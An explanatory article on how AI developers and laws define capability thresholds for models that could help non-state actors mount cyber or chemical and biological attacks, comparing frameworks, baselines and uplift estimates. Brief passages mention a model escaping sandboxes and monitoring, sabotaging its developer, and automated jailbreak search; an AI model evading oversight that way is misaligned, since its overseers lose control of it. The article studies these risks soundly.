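# Why AI agents that could help non-state actors mount cyber or CBRN attacks are treated as a distinct safety threshold

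## What a capability threshold is, and whose attacks it concerns

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, defined in advance, at which the model's developer must add safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models have set several such thresholds, and some laws now set similar ones. One group marks the point at which a model could meaningfully help individuals, terrorist groups or criminals carry out a severe cyber attack or an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer can release a model below that point with its ordinary precautions, but for a model above it, the developer is expected to block some uses, check who gets access to others, and guard the model against theft.

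Two OpenAI models fall on either side of such a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out before OpenAI had given any model its top cyber rating, failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that rating, succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested the models without the guardrails used in the public versions, so the result measures ability and is weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber could do.

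The rating is called Critical, the higher of two levels in OpenAI's safety policy. High is for models that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is for models that open new ones. The rating led to a more restricted product for users. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its default limits on riskier requests and conceded that this obstructs some legitimate research into software flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for the security work that OpenAI permits, although it performs better at attacks in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also isolated its research environments more thoroughly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. Infobae connects those steps with a separate rating, for AI that helps to improve AI, but *GPT-6.2 Astra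 and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage of the system card in which OpenAI says it also strengthened its internal security against malicious misuse by people.

The threshold is meant to address the risk that people who want to cause mass harm but lack the skill could get it from a model available to anyone with an account. The damage could be enormous and happen too fast for a developer to react, so safeguards have to be ready beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adds two conditions that keep the list of such risks short. There must be a credible path from the model to the harm, and the model must add danger beyond what a search engine or another existing tool already offers.

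### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It suggests that a company could call its models "pre-frontier" if they are less capable than the state of the art of early 2024.

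A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that its developer produces through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters or monitoring. Capability thresholds therefore bring duties to protect the weights from theft as well as duties about how the model is used. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January partly to protect its weights better.

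An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. GPT-6.2 Astra worked this way in the institute's test. The designers had planted no route into the network, and the model found one on its own.

CBRN groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which can all kill many people but have little in common technically. In practice the policies concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, which are the subject of Anthropic's current weapons thresholds and METR's threshold.

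Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from biology, where the same ability that speeds up drug discovery could lower the barriers to a biological weapon. Similarly, a person who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. A developer therefore cannot just remove the knowledge. Security researchers now get less help from GPT-6.2 Astra because of a safeguard aimed at other people.

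Uplift is how much more likely an attacker is to succeed with the AI system than without it. METR proposes to measure it by giving people without expertise safe tasks that resemble parts of weapons work, and comparing those who have the model's help with those who do not. A model can know a great deal and still give little uplift if a textbook would have helped as much. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline, which is the set of tools the attacker is assumed to have already. A new model may add a lot compared with the best models of 2023 but almost nothing compared with its current competitors.

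### The if-then form

These policies are conditional. If a model can do X, the developer must put safeguards Y in place. METR's template puts these conditions in a table with blanks for each company to fill in. Under the template, if a model could help someone without the relevant expertise make a chemical or biological weapon, the company must secure its weights against theft by most cybercrime groups and insiders. Before release, it must also make the model's refusals and filters strong enough to deny malicious users any meaningful help. The company bears the burden of proof, so if it cannot rule out that a model has this ability, it must put the safeguards in place anyway, or halt development and deployment until it can.

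Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025 and which Anthropic has since replaced, allowed the company to deploy models on either side of a threshold. If a model's abilities were well short of the thresholds, Anthropic's ordinary protections, called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), were enough. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only once the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

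Capability thresholds entered company policy in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September of that year. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework within months, and METR wrote an early primer on the idea. Policies like these are usually called frontier safety frameworks. AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, more than a dozen of them had published frameworks by mid-2025.

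If-then commitments are appealing partly because a company names its trigger before it has a finished product to sell, when it finds it easiest to be strict. The Forum's more practical reason is that a concrete trigger keeps developers from paying for safeguards years too early or adding them too late. How firmly a company commits to those safeguards is a separate question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that the company recommends to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone.

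Separate thresholds cover AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a prospectus filing of 10 November 2026, declared that it had met its own threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. Other thresholds cover AI that escapes its developer's control or sabotages its work, which is dangerous even without a human attacker.

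### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is easy to mistake for a limit on risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure:

- A compute threshold counts the computing power that went into training. Anyone with the records can check it, but it is a poor guide to danger, since better methods keep producing capable models from less computing and some large models are harmless.
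- A capability threshold names something that the model can do.
- A risk threshold sets a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a size.
- An outcome threshold, which Meta uses, starts from a catastrophe that the developer wants to prevent and tests whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario that ends there.

A model crosses the capability threshold if it could guide a novice through the production of a known chemical weapon, regardless of any filters. In these policies, a novice is a person with basic technical training and no specialist expertise. The risk depends on much more than capability. The expected added harm is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by the rise in each one's chance of success, multiplied by the damage that a success would do. A capability threshold deals mainly with the middle term, assessed with the safeguards switched off, while a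 risk threshold caps the whole product. Good filters lower the risk and publishing the weights raises it, but neither changes the model's capability. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* when he writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyber attack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

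In principle, a risk threshold is better than a capability threshold because harm is what people care about. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour and have failure data to check it against. Nobody has comparable data on mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI help, and attackers, unlike aircraft parts, would adapt to the defenses they met.

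There is also no agreement on how large a harm must be to count. METR's template suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The UK government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. A draft US bill from Anthropic, obtained by Politico and described in Dagens PS's *Kravet från Anthropic*, sets the threshold at 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft doesn't quantify how likely the harm must be, and refers only to an acute risk.

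So developers have mostly settled on capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risk and more closely tied to harm than computing power is. The Forum calls this a compromise. Testing only a model's capabilities ignores the setting in which people will use it. Many frameworks address this by having the developer judge, once a model crosses the capability threshold, whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough for release. This judgement is a kind of risk threshold, though usually one without numbers.

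### Who the attackers are

A non-state actor is an individual or group that does not act for a government. But Anthropic and METR sort attackers more by skill and money than by allegiance. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Attacker | What the attacker brings | Place in the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | One person's skill, savings and time | Anthropic's first chemical and biological threshold, for people with a basic technical background |
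| Cult or terrorist group | Several members, pooled money, premises, perhaps a wish to kill many people | The same threshold, and Anthropic's second one if the group can spend millions and recruit good scientists |
| Criminal gang | Working skill in cyber crime, a profit motive | At its chemical and biological threshold, METR wants weights that most such gangs could not steal |
| State-backed team | A government's money, tools or protection | Anthropic's industry recommendations mention users with the backing of top-tier states at the threshold for automated research |
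| State | Its own laboratories, spies and hackers | METR requires defences against the top-priority operations of state hackers only at the threshold for automated AI research |

The order is loose, since a large ransomware gang may be better at hacking than a small country. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities, which could describe either a rich cult or a modest government weapons programme. Anthropic has at times named states explicitly, as in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that would substantially help "moderately resourced state programs".

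States are still a marginal concern. A government that employs weapons scientists has less to gain from a model's advice, and it can try to steal the model's weights, while a lone attacker has to go through the public product and its filters. Anthropic does prepare for state-sponsored attackers, though. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks, which are ways of making a model give answers that its safeguards should block. The company hoped that such a system could eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams too.

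A hypothetical ransomware gang shows how blurred the boundary between state and non-state attackers is. The gang's government leaves it alone as long as it attacks only foreigners. Its members are private criminals working for profit, but unlike most criminals, they have had years to work without fear of arrest, and perhaps an occasional tip from an official. If the government starts to suggest targets, the gang becomes a state-backed team with the same people and the same computers. An AI developer could not see this change, and safeguards it designed to make a small criminal group give up would face a far more patient opponent.

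The second case is a scientist at a state laboratory who decides, for private reasons, to carry out an attack. The state supplied the training and the access to dangerous material, but the scientist is acting alone. A threshold written around novices does not describe this attacker. A model might add nothing to what the scientist already knows, or it might supply the one skill outside the scientist's field, in which case the uplift would be large.

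AI companies have the same problem with their own staff. Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the attackers it was meant to stop, highly sophisticated employees compromised by a state. The company then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The problem is harder still with users, because a developer has little information beyond account details and the requests themselves, and a scientist in a government programme could ask much the same questions as one working for a private group. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

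## How companies and laws word the threshold

Developers can rarely tell who a user works for, so most definitions of the threshold describe what an attacker lacks and what the model would have to supply. The definitions are similar, but small differences in wording change which models cross the threshold and how soon.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the company's High and Critical levels. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that the document no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI still used both levels on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a few vetted customers. It rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity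 rating* reports. Anthropic's definitions come from version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026. Its system cards, which it publishes with each model, call the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2.

The table takes its biological thresholds for Google DeepMind and Meta from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which collected them in May 2025. Google has since changed its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) reports that the company sharpened its definitions in September 2025. An April 2026 update added a lower set of levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

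California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both. The last row shows how that document describes what the two texts cover.

| Threshold | Who is helped | With what | How much | Compared with | Size of harm |
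|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or making a regulated or novel biological one from start to finish | Enables the expert, or does all the work | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
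| OpenAI, High, cyber | Nobody in particular | Operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Removes bottlenecks to scale, for instance by automating the work | Existing bottlenecks | As in the first row |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody in particular | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | Works without human intervention, or from a high-level goal alone | None stated | Catastrophe, for instance through hacked military or industrial systems |
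| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a novel agent from start to finish | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
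| Google DeepMind (May 2025) | A low-resourced actor | Dual-use scientific protocols | A substantial increase in ability | None stated | A mass casualty event |
| Meta (May 2025) | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex chemical and biological workflows | Enough ability to succeed | Research and tools available at the time | None in this clause |
| EU Code and SB 53, as OpenAI applies them | Malicious actors | CBRN attacks or accidents, and large-scale sophisticated cyber attacks | Significantly lower barriers or significantly greater impact | None stated | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |

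### Non-expert uplift

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found much the same biological threshold in all six. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". It was the only threshold on which the companies fully agreed, although several also had a threshold for skilled attackers. The Forum also warned that an attacker who has the information may still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, so a developer should treat crossing the threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or safeguards.

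The companies define the non-expert differently. OpenAI and Anthropic mean a novice, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic training. Google's 2025 wording referred to an actor with few resources, who could be an expert chemist with no money. Microsoft rated a model High if it gave meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a science education, and Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's Critical level is mostly about novel weapons, so the same label can refer to different kinds of model at the two companies.

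The companies' thresholds also differ in how much of the attack the model must help with. OpenAI's High level requires only that a novice can create the weapon, while Anthropic's CB-1 requires that the novice can make or obtain it and deploy it. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon but not deploying it would therefore be High at OpenAI and arguably below the threshold at Anthropic.

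The amount of help is the vaguest element. Companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each developer must judge what these words mean. Amazon was stricter in one respect, requiring that a non-expert be able to produce and deploy a weapon *reliably*. A novice who succeeded once in ten attempts might have had meaningful assistance by OpenAI's standard but would hardly count as reliable by Amazon's. OpenAI comes closest to an explanation in its legal document, where help at the High level resembles a direct conversation with a subject-matter expert, includes accurate troubleshooting, and would be difficult for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals.

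### The choice of baseline

OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which already included GPT-4. Its current wording sets no baseline for known weapons. In May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for a funded attacker with up to a year to work and no specialist expertise at the start. Amazon and Meta used the research and tools publicly available at the time of the assessment as their baseline.

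A hypothetical example shows how the choice of baseline affects when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that a novice with the tools of 2021 has a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain weapon, that each generation of models multiplies the chance by 1.5, and that a company considers a tripling significant. Against a 2021 baseline, the third generation crosses the threshold, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. If the first two generations came out by the end of 2023, the fifth is the first to cross it against a 2023 baseline. If the company compares each model only with the previous generation, no model ever crosses it, because each step adds only 50 percent, even though by the tenth generation the novice's chance is almost 6 percent, about 58 times what it was in 2021.

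The Forum calls this last problem a "shifting goalpost". A fixed year avoids it, and also stops a developer from arguing that its model is below the threshold because a rival already sells something similar. But if, years from now, free models and ordinary software give a novice most of the same help, a new model will still cross the 2021 threshold, and its developer will have to restrict it for a much smaller gain in safety. The Forum says a fixed year may be too inflexible for the long term and leaves open which baseline is right.

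A fixed baseline errs towards caution, which seems the better mistake while the size of the danger is unclear.

### How large a harm

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Critical level in biology involves something worse, a biological agent comparable to a new member of the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, which OpenAI describes as deadly and easily transmitted. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic gives no figure for CB-1. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic addresses statutory definitions like SB 53's in separate documents.

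The legal threshold is set at a much smaller scale of harm. OpenAI's compliance document covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses nearly the same numbers. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of harm, which differ at least 20-fold in deaths and 100-fold in dollars.

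Yet the biological and chemical levels in the two OpenAI documents have almost identical wording. The legal document calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3 instead of High and Critical, and its Tier 2 also refers to novices, known threats and the tools of 2021. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the legal document as an application of parts of it. So the size of the harm mainly affects which dangers OpenAI tracks. It has little effect on how a particular model is classified, because the High level has no minimum number of victims. Anthropic includes the size of the harm in its definition of the capability, so a model that could help a graduate make only a weapon with a dozen likely victims would not reach CB-1.

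### Anthropic's revision of May 2026

Anthropic has changed its upper weapons threshold more than once. In May 2025 it still covered models that could substantially help state programmes by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers. By early 2026 it covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whether or not those teams belonged to a state.

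Since version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, a model has had to replace scarce human expertise, not just assist, to cross the CB-2 threshold. That expertise is the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. The model must enable a well-resourced team to carry out the whole project, from designing the chemical or biological agent to spreading it, when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

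Suppose a model halves the time that a team of capable biologists needs, but the team still cannot finish without a leading specialist. There was a strong case that such a model crossed the threshold under the earlier wording, but it does not under the new one. Any model that can replace the specialist also helps the team a great deal, but many models could help that much without replacing anyone, so the new threshold is at least as high as the old one and probably higher.

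In a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic says the revision clarifies what it had always meant and does not change the substance. It adds that its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the threshold would still work under the new definition. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish that the threshold stayed the same, because an argument that a model falls short of a lower threshold also applies to a higher one. A model that crossed the old threshold but not the new one would be a harder test. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might see it differently.

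The new wording is still defensible. It is hard to define what counts as "assistance" to an expert team, since a good search engine assists experts too. Lacking a specialist is a more definite obstacle, and a model that could fill that role would let many more groups attempt something that very few can do now.

### Cyber attacks

OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber attacks, while Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold. Its four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and the automation of research.

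Anthropic's clearest explanation is in the May 2025 version of its policy, which listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. The company said neither the exact threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. It also thought that by the time models reached the threshold, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Version 3.4 does not repeat this explanation. Anthropic can still limit Claude's help with hacking, but its policy does not state a level of hacking ability at which it must do so.

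OpenAI gives two reasons for including cyber. The first is that models that remove the bottlenecks on malicious activity could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by multiplying attacks of existing kinds. The second, which doesn't involve criminals, is that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act on its own for long periods might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, leaving the company unable to track any other risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cyber, and notes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

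The cyber definitions, unlike the biological ones, describe what the model can do without mentioning a user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at the Critical level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's legal document, however, adds a beneficiary to the lower level by requiring "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

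### Three attackers

*A biology graduate acting alone* to make a known biological weapon is the person most of the definitions describe. A model that would give the graduate enough help counts as High at OpenAI and is past CB-1 at Anthropic. It also fits Google's 2025 wording if the graduate has little money and the attack could cause mass casualties. Amazon's definition may not apply, because it covered only people who are not subject-matter experts, and a microbiology graduate might count as an expert. Meta's definition referred to small cells, and it is unclear whether that includes one person.

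*A cult with millions of dollars and trained scientists* is a harder case, and the answer depends on what the cult wants. If it wants a known weapon, a model that helped only people as skilled as its scientists would not reach OpenAI's High level or CB-1, because those people are not novices. OpenAI puts minor help to experts in its lowest tier. In 2025, Microsoft's Medium level did cover some assistance to someone with a relevant doctorate. In practice, a model that is useful to experts will often be useful to novices too. If it crosses the threshold for that reason, its safeguards also apply to the cult.

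If the cult wants a novel weapon, it closely matches the well-resourced team that Anthropic has in mind for CB-2. To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the specialist the cult could not recruit, through every stage up to the attack. To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, the model would only have to enable one of the cult's experts to develop the agent. OpenAI could therefore rate a model Critical while Anthropic considered an equally capable one to be below CB-2. A cult with the same money but no scientists would, like the graduate, fall under the thresholds for known weapons. The assessment of the original cult would also apply to a small state programme with the same budget and staff, because CB-2 depends on the team's resources and the expertise it lacks.

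*A ransomware gang* already knows how to break into networks but lacks the time and staff to attack more of them. No weapons threshold or row in Anthropic's table applies to it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that automated the gang's attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets would be rated High, whatever the gang's skill. The model would be rated Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself. Government funding for the gang would not change either rating.

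The legal definition of harm fits this attacker less well. A gang that does $2 million of damage to each of 1,000 companies causes $2 billion in total, but no single attack comes near the law's $1 billion threshold. Whether the campaign meets the threshold depends on whether a thousand similar break-ins with the same model count as one incident or a thousand.

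## The argument for a separate tier, premise by premise

The attackers in these definitions all lack something that a model might supply. The argument for giving them a threshold of their own, with stricter safeguards above it, has six premises:

1. More people want to cause mass harm than are able to.
2. A capable AI model can supply the skill they lack.
3. Non-state attackers are harder to deter than states, so it matters more to deny them the capability.
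4. One successful attack could kill thousands of people, and nobody could undo it.
5. AI does not strengthen defence by as much as it strengthens attack.
6. A fixed line is a sensible tool, although models improve continuously.

Anthropic made much of this argument in the October 2024 version of its policy, when its threshold still covered all CBRN weapons. It wrote that a model past the threshold could greatly increase the number of actors able to do such damage, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

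OpenAI uses a checklist. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to tracking a capability closely, and preparing safeguards for it, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario ends in harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe.
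- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

Nuclear and radiological weapons do not yet meet all five criteria, so OpenAI keeps them on a separate list for further research. AI that speeds up AI research does meet them, in OpenAI's view, even though it needs no attacker. The criteria therefore explain why some capabilities get a threshold, but not why individuals and small groups deserve special concern. The main sources for that argument are Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a philosophy paper, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026.

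### Intent and ability

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. An inventive science student could then have destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would have done so, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls people who would cause such destruction even if they suffered badly for it the "apocalyptic residual". They are a tiny fraction of humanity, but a large enough population will include some of them. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

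Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. Amodei fears that a model would break this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

However, attackers with such motives are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks almost never happen. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use a bioweapon. The rarity of attacks is good evidence about skilled people, but much weaker evidence about people who want to attack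 and lack the skill, because they would not appear in a record of biological attacks however many of them there were.

Such people might also not want this kind of weapon, which Amodei considers the best objection to his own view. A pathogen could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work could take months, even with a model's guidance, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. Amodei answers that motives change, that ideological terrorists do plan patiently, and that even if the motive is very rare, one person acting on it is enough. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

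"Only once" shows that the risk is above zero, but not how much protection is justified. That depends on how many people would try, and not all estimates support Amodei's account of who they are. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly chance that a person able to make a virus would try to make one for an attack. The estimate was about 0.3 in a million for biologists with a laboratory doctorate and about 0.03 in a million for science graduates. That makes the specialist ten times as likely to try, perhaps because someone who works with viruses is more likely to think of one as a weapon. Both numbers are judgements, since nobody has data on this.

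### Whether a model can supply the skill

Amodei worries less about a model supplying facts than about it coaching an average person through a process that takes weeks or months. The model would help whenever something went wrong, as technical support does with a computer. Righetti distinguishes three kinds of help: finding a dangerous virus, teaching the laboratory work, and planning the attack while avoiding the authorities. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the others. An attacker who uses a known virus doesn't need help finding one, but still needs to be able to make and use it.

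By Amodei's account, sceptics said in 2023 that search engines already gave people everything a model could. When models began to offer more, the sceptics replied that a model still could not help with the whole process. The evidence was thin at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and found them early-stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. By mid-2025, Amodei writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections.

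Another dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in the lab and seldom write down. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured that bioweapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may not change this much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who performed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

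That case only partly supports the argument for a threshold. It suggests that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone, so a model's written advice might be enough for others. But he was making an explosive, and growing a virus takes different skills. And if tacit knowledge matters little, determined people could already follow published instructions, which leaves less for a model to add. The premise is strongest when most of the method is written down but a novice cannot find it, put it together or work out why an attempt failed.

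A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks argues that the most important AI tools for designing viruses are specialised models, which cost a fraction of what Claude or GPT cost to develop. If so, stronger safeguards on the big general models would do less to prevent biological attacks than to prevent cyber attacks. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Transformer that he expects people to start sending their biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. A novice would then reach those tools through a general model, whose safeguards could stop them, but an expert could still use the tools directly.

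### Multiplying the factors

A simple formula combines intent and skill:

Expected successful attacks a year = people with intent × share with the skill × chance of success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack, 0.1% of them have the skill, and a skilled attacker succeeds 10% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. If a new model raises the skilled share to 2%, the expected number rises to 2 a year. If a safeguard denies help to 90% of the people the model would newly enable, the skilled share is 0.29% (the original 0.1% plus a tenth of the added 1.9%), and the expected number is 0.29 a year. The last column repeats the calculation with a tenth as many people who want to attack.

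| Situation | Share with the skill | Attacks a year, 1,000 people with intent | Attacks a year, 100 people with intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Safeguard stops half of the newly able | 1.05% | 1.05 | 0.105 |
| Safeguard stops 90% of the newly able | 0.29% | 0.29 | 0.029 |

If motives are rarer, every figure falls and a safeguard prevents fewer attacks, but the model without safeguards still multiplies the number of attacks by 20. In this example, even a safeguard that stops 90% of the people the model makes newly able to attack leaves nearly three times as many attacks as before the model came out.

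Righetti attempted this calculation for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He used six factors, adding the chance that the authorities stop the attacker, the chance that the virus spreads, and the number of deaths if it does. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and could also help plan the attack. Without further safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%, so the increase could be almost zero or very large. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave lower estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

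Righetti also assumed that science graduates who could make a virus would be twice as likely to try once AI could help them. The simple formula leaves out this increase because it holds the number of people with intent fixed.

### The forecasting survey

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger group of experts for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. It asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change in 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had reached a certain level on a test by early 2026.

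The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Even if every such epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, that increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally put catastrophic biological risks lower than experts did.

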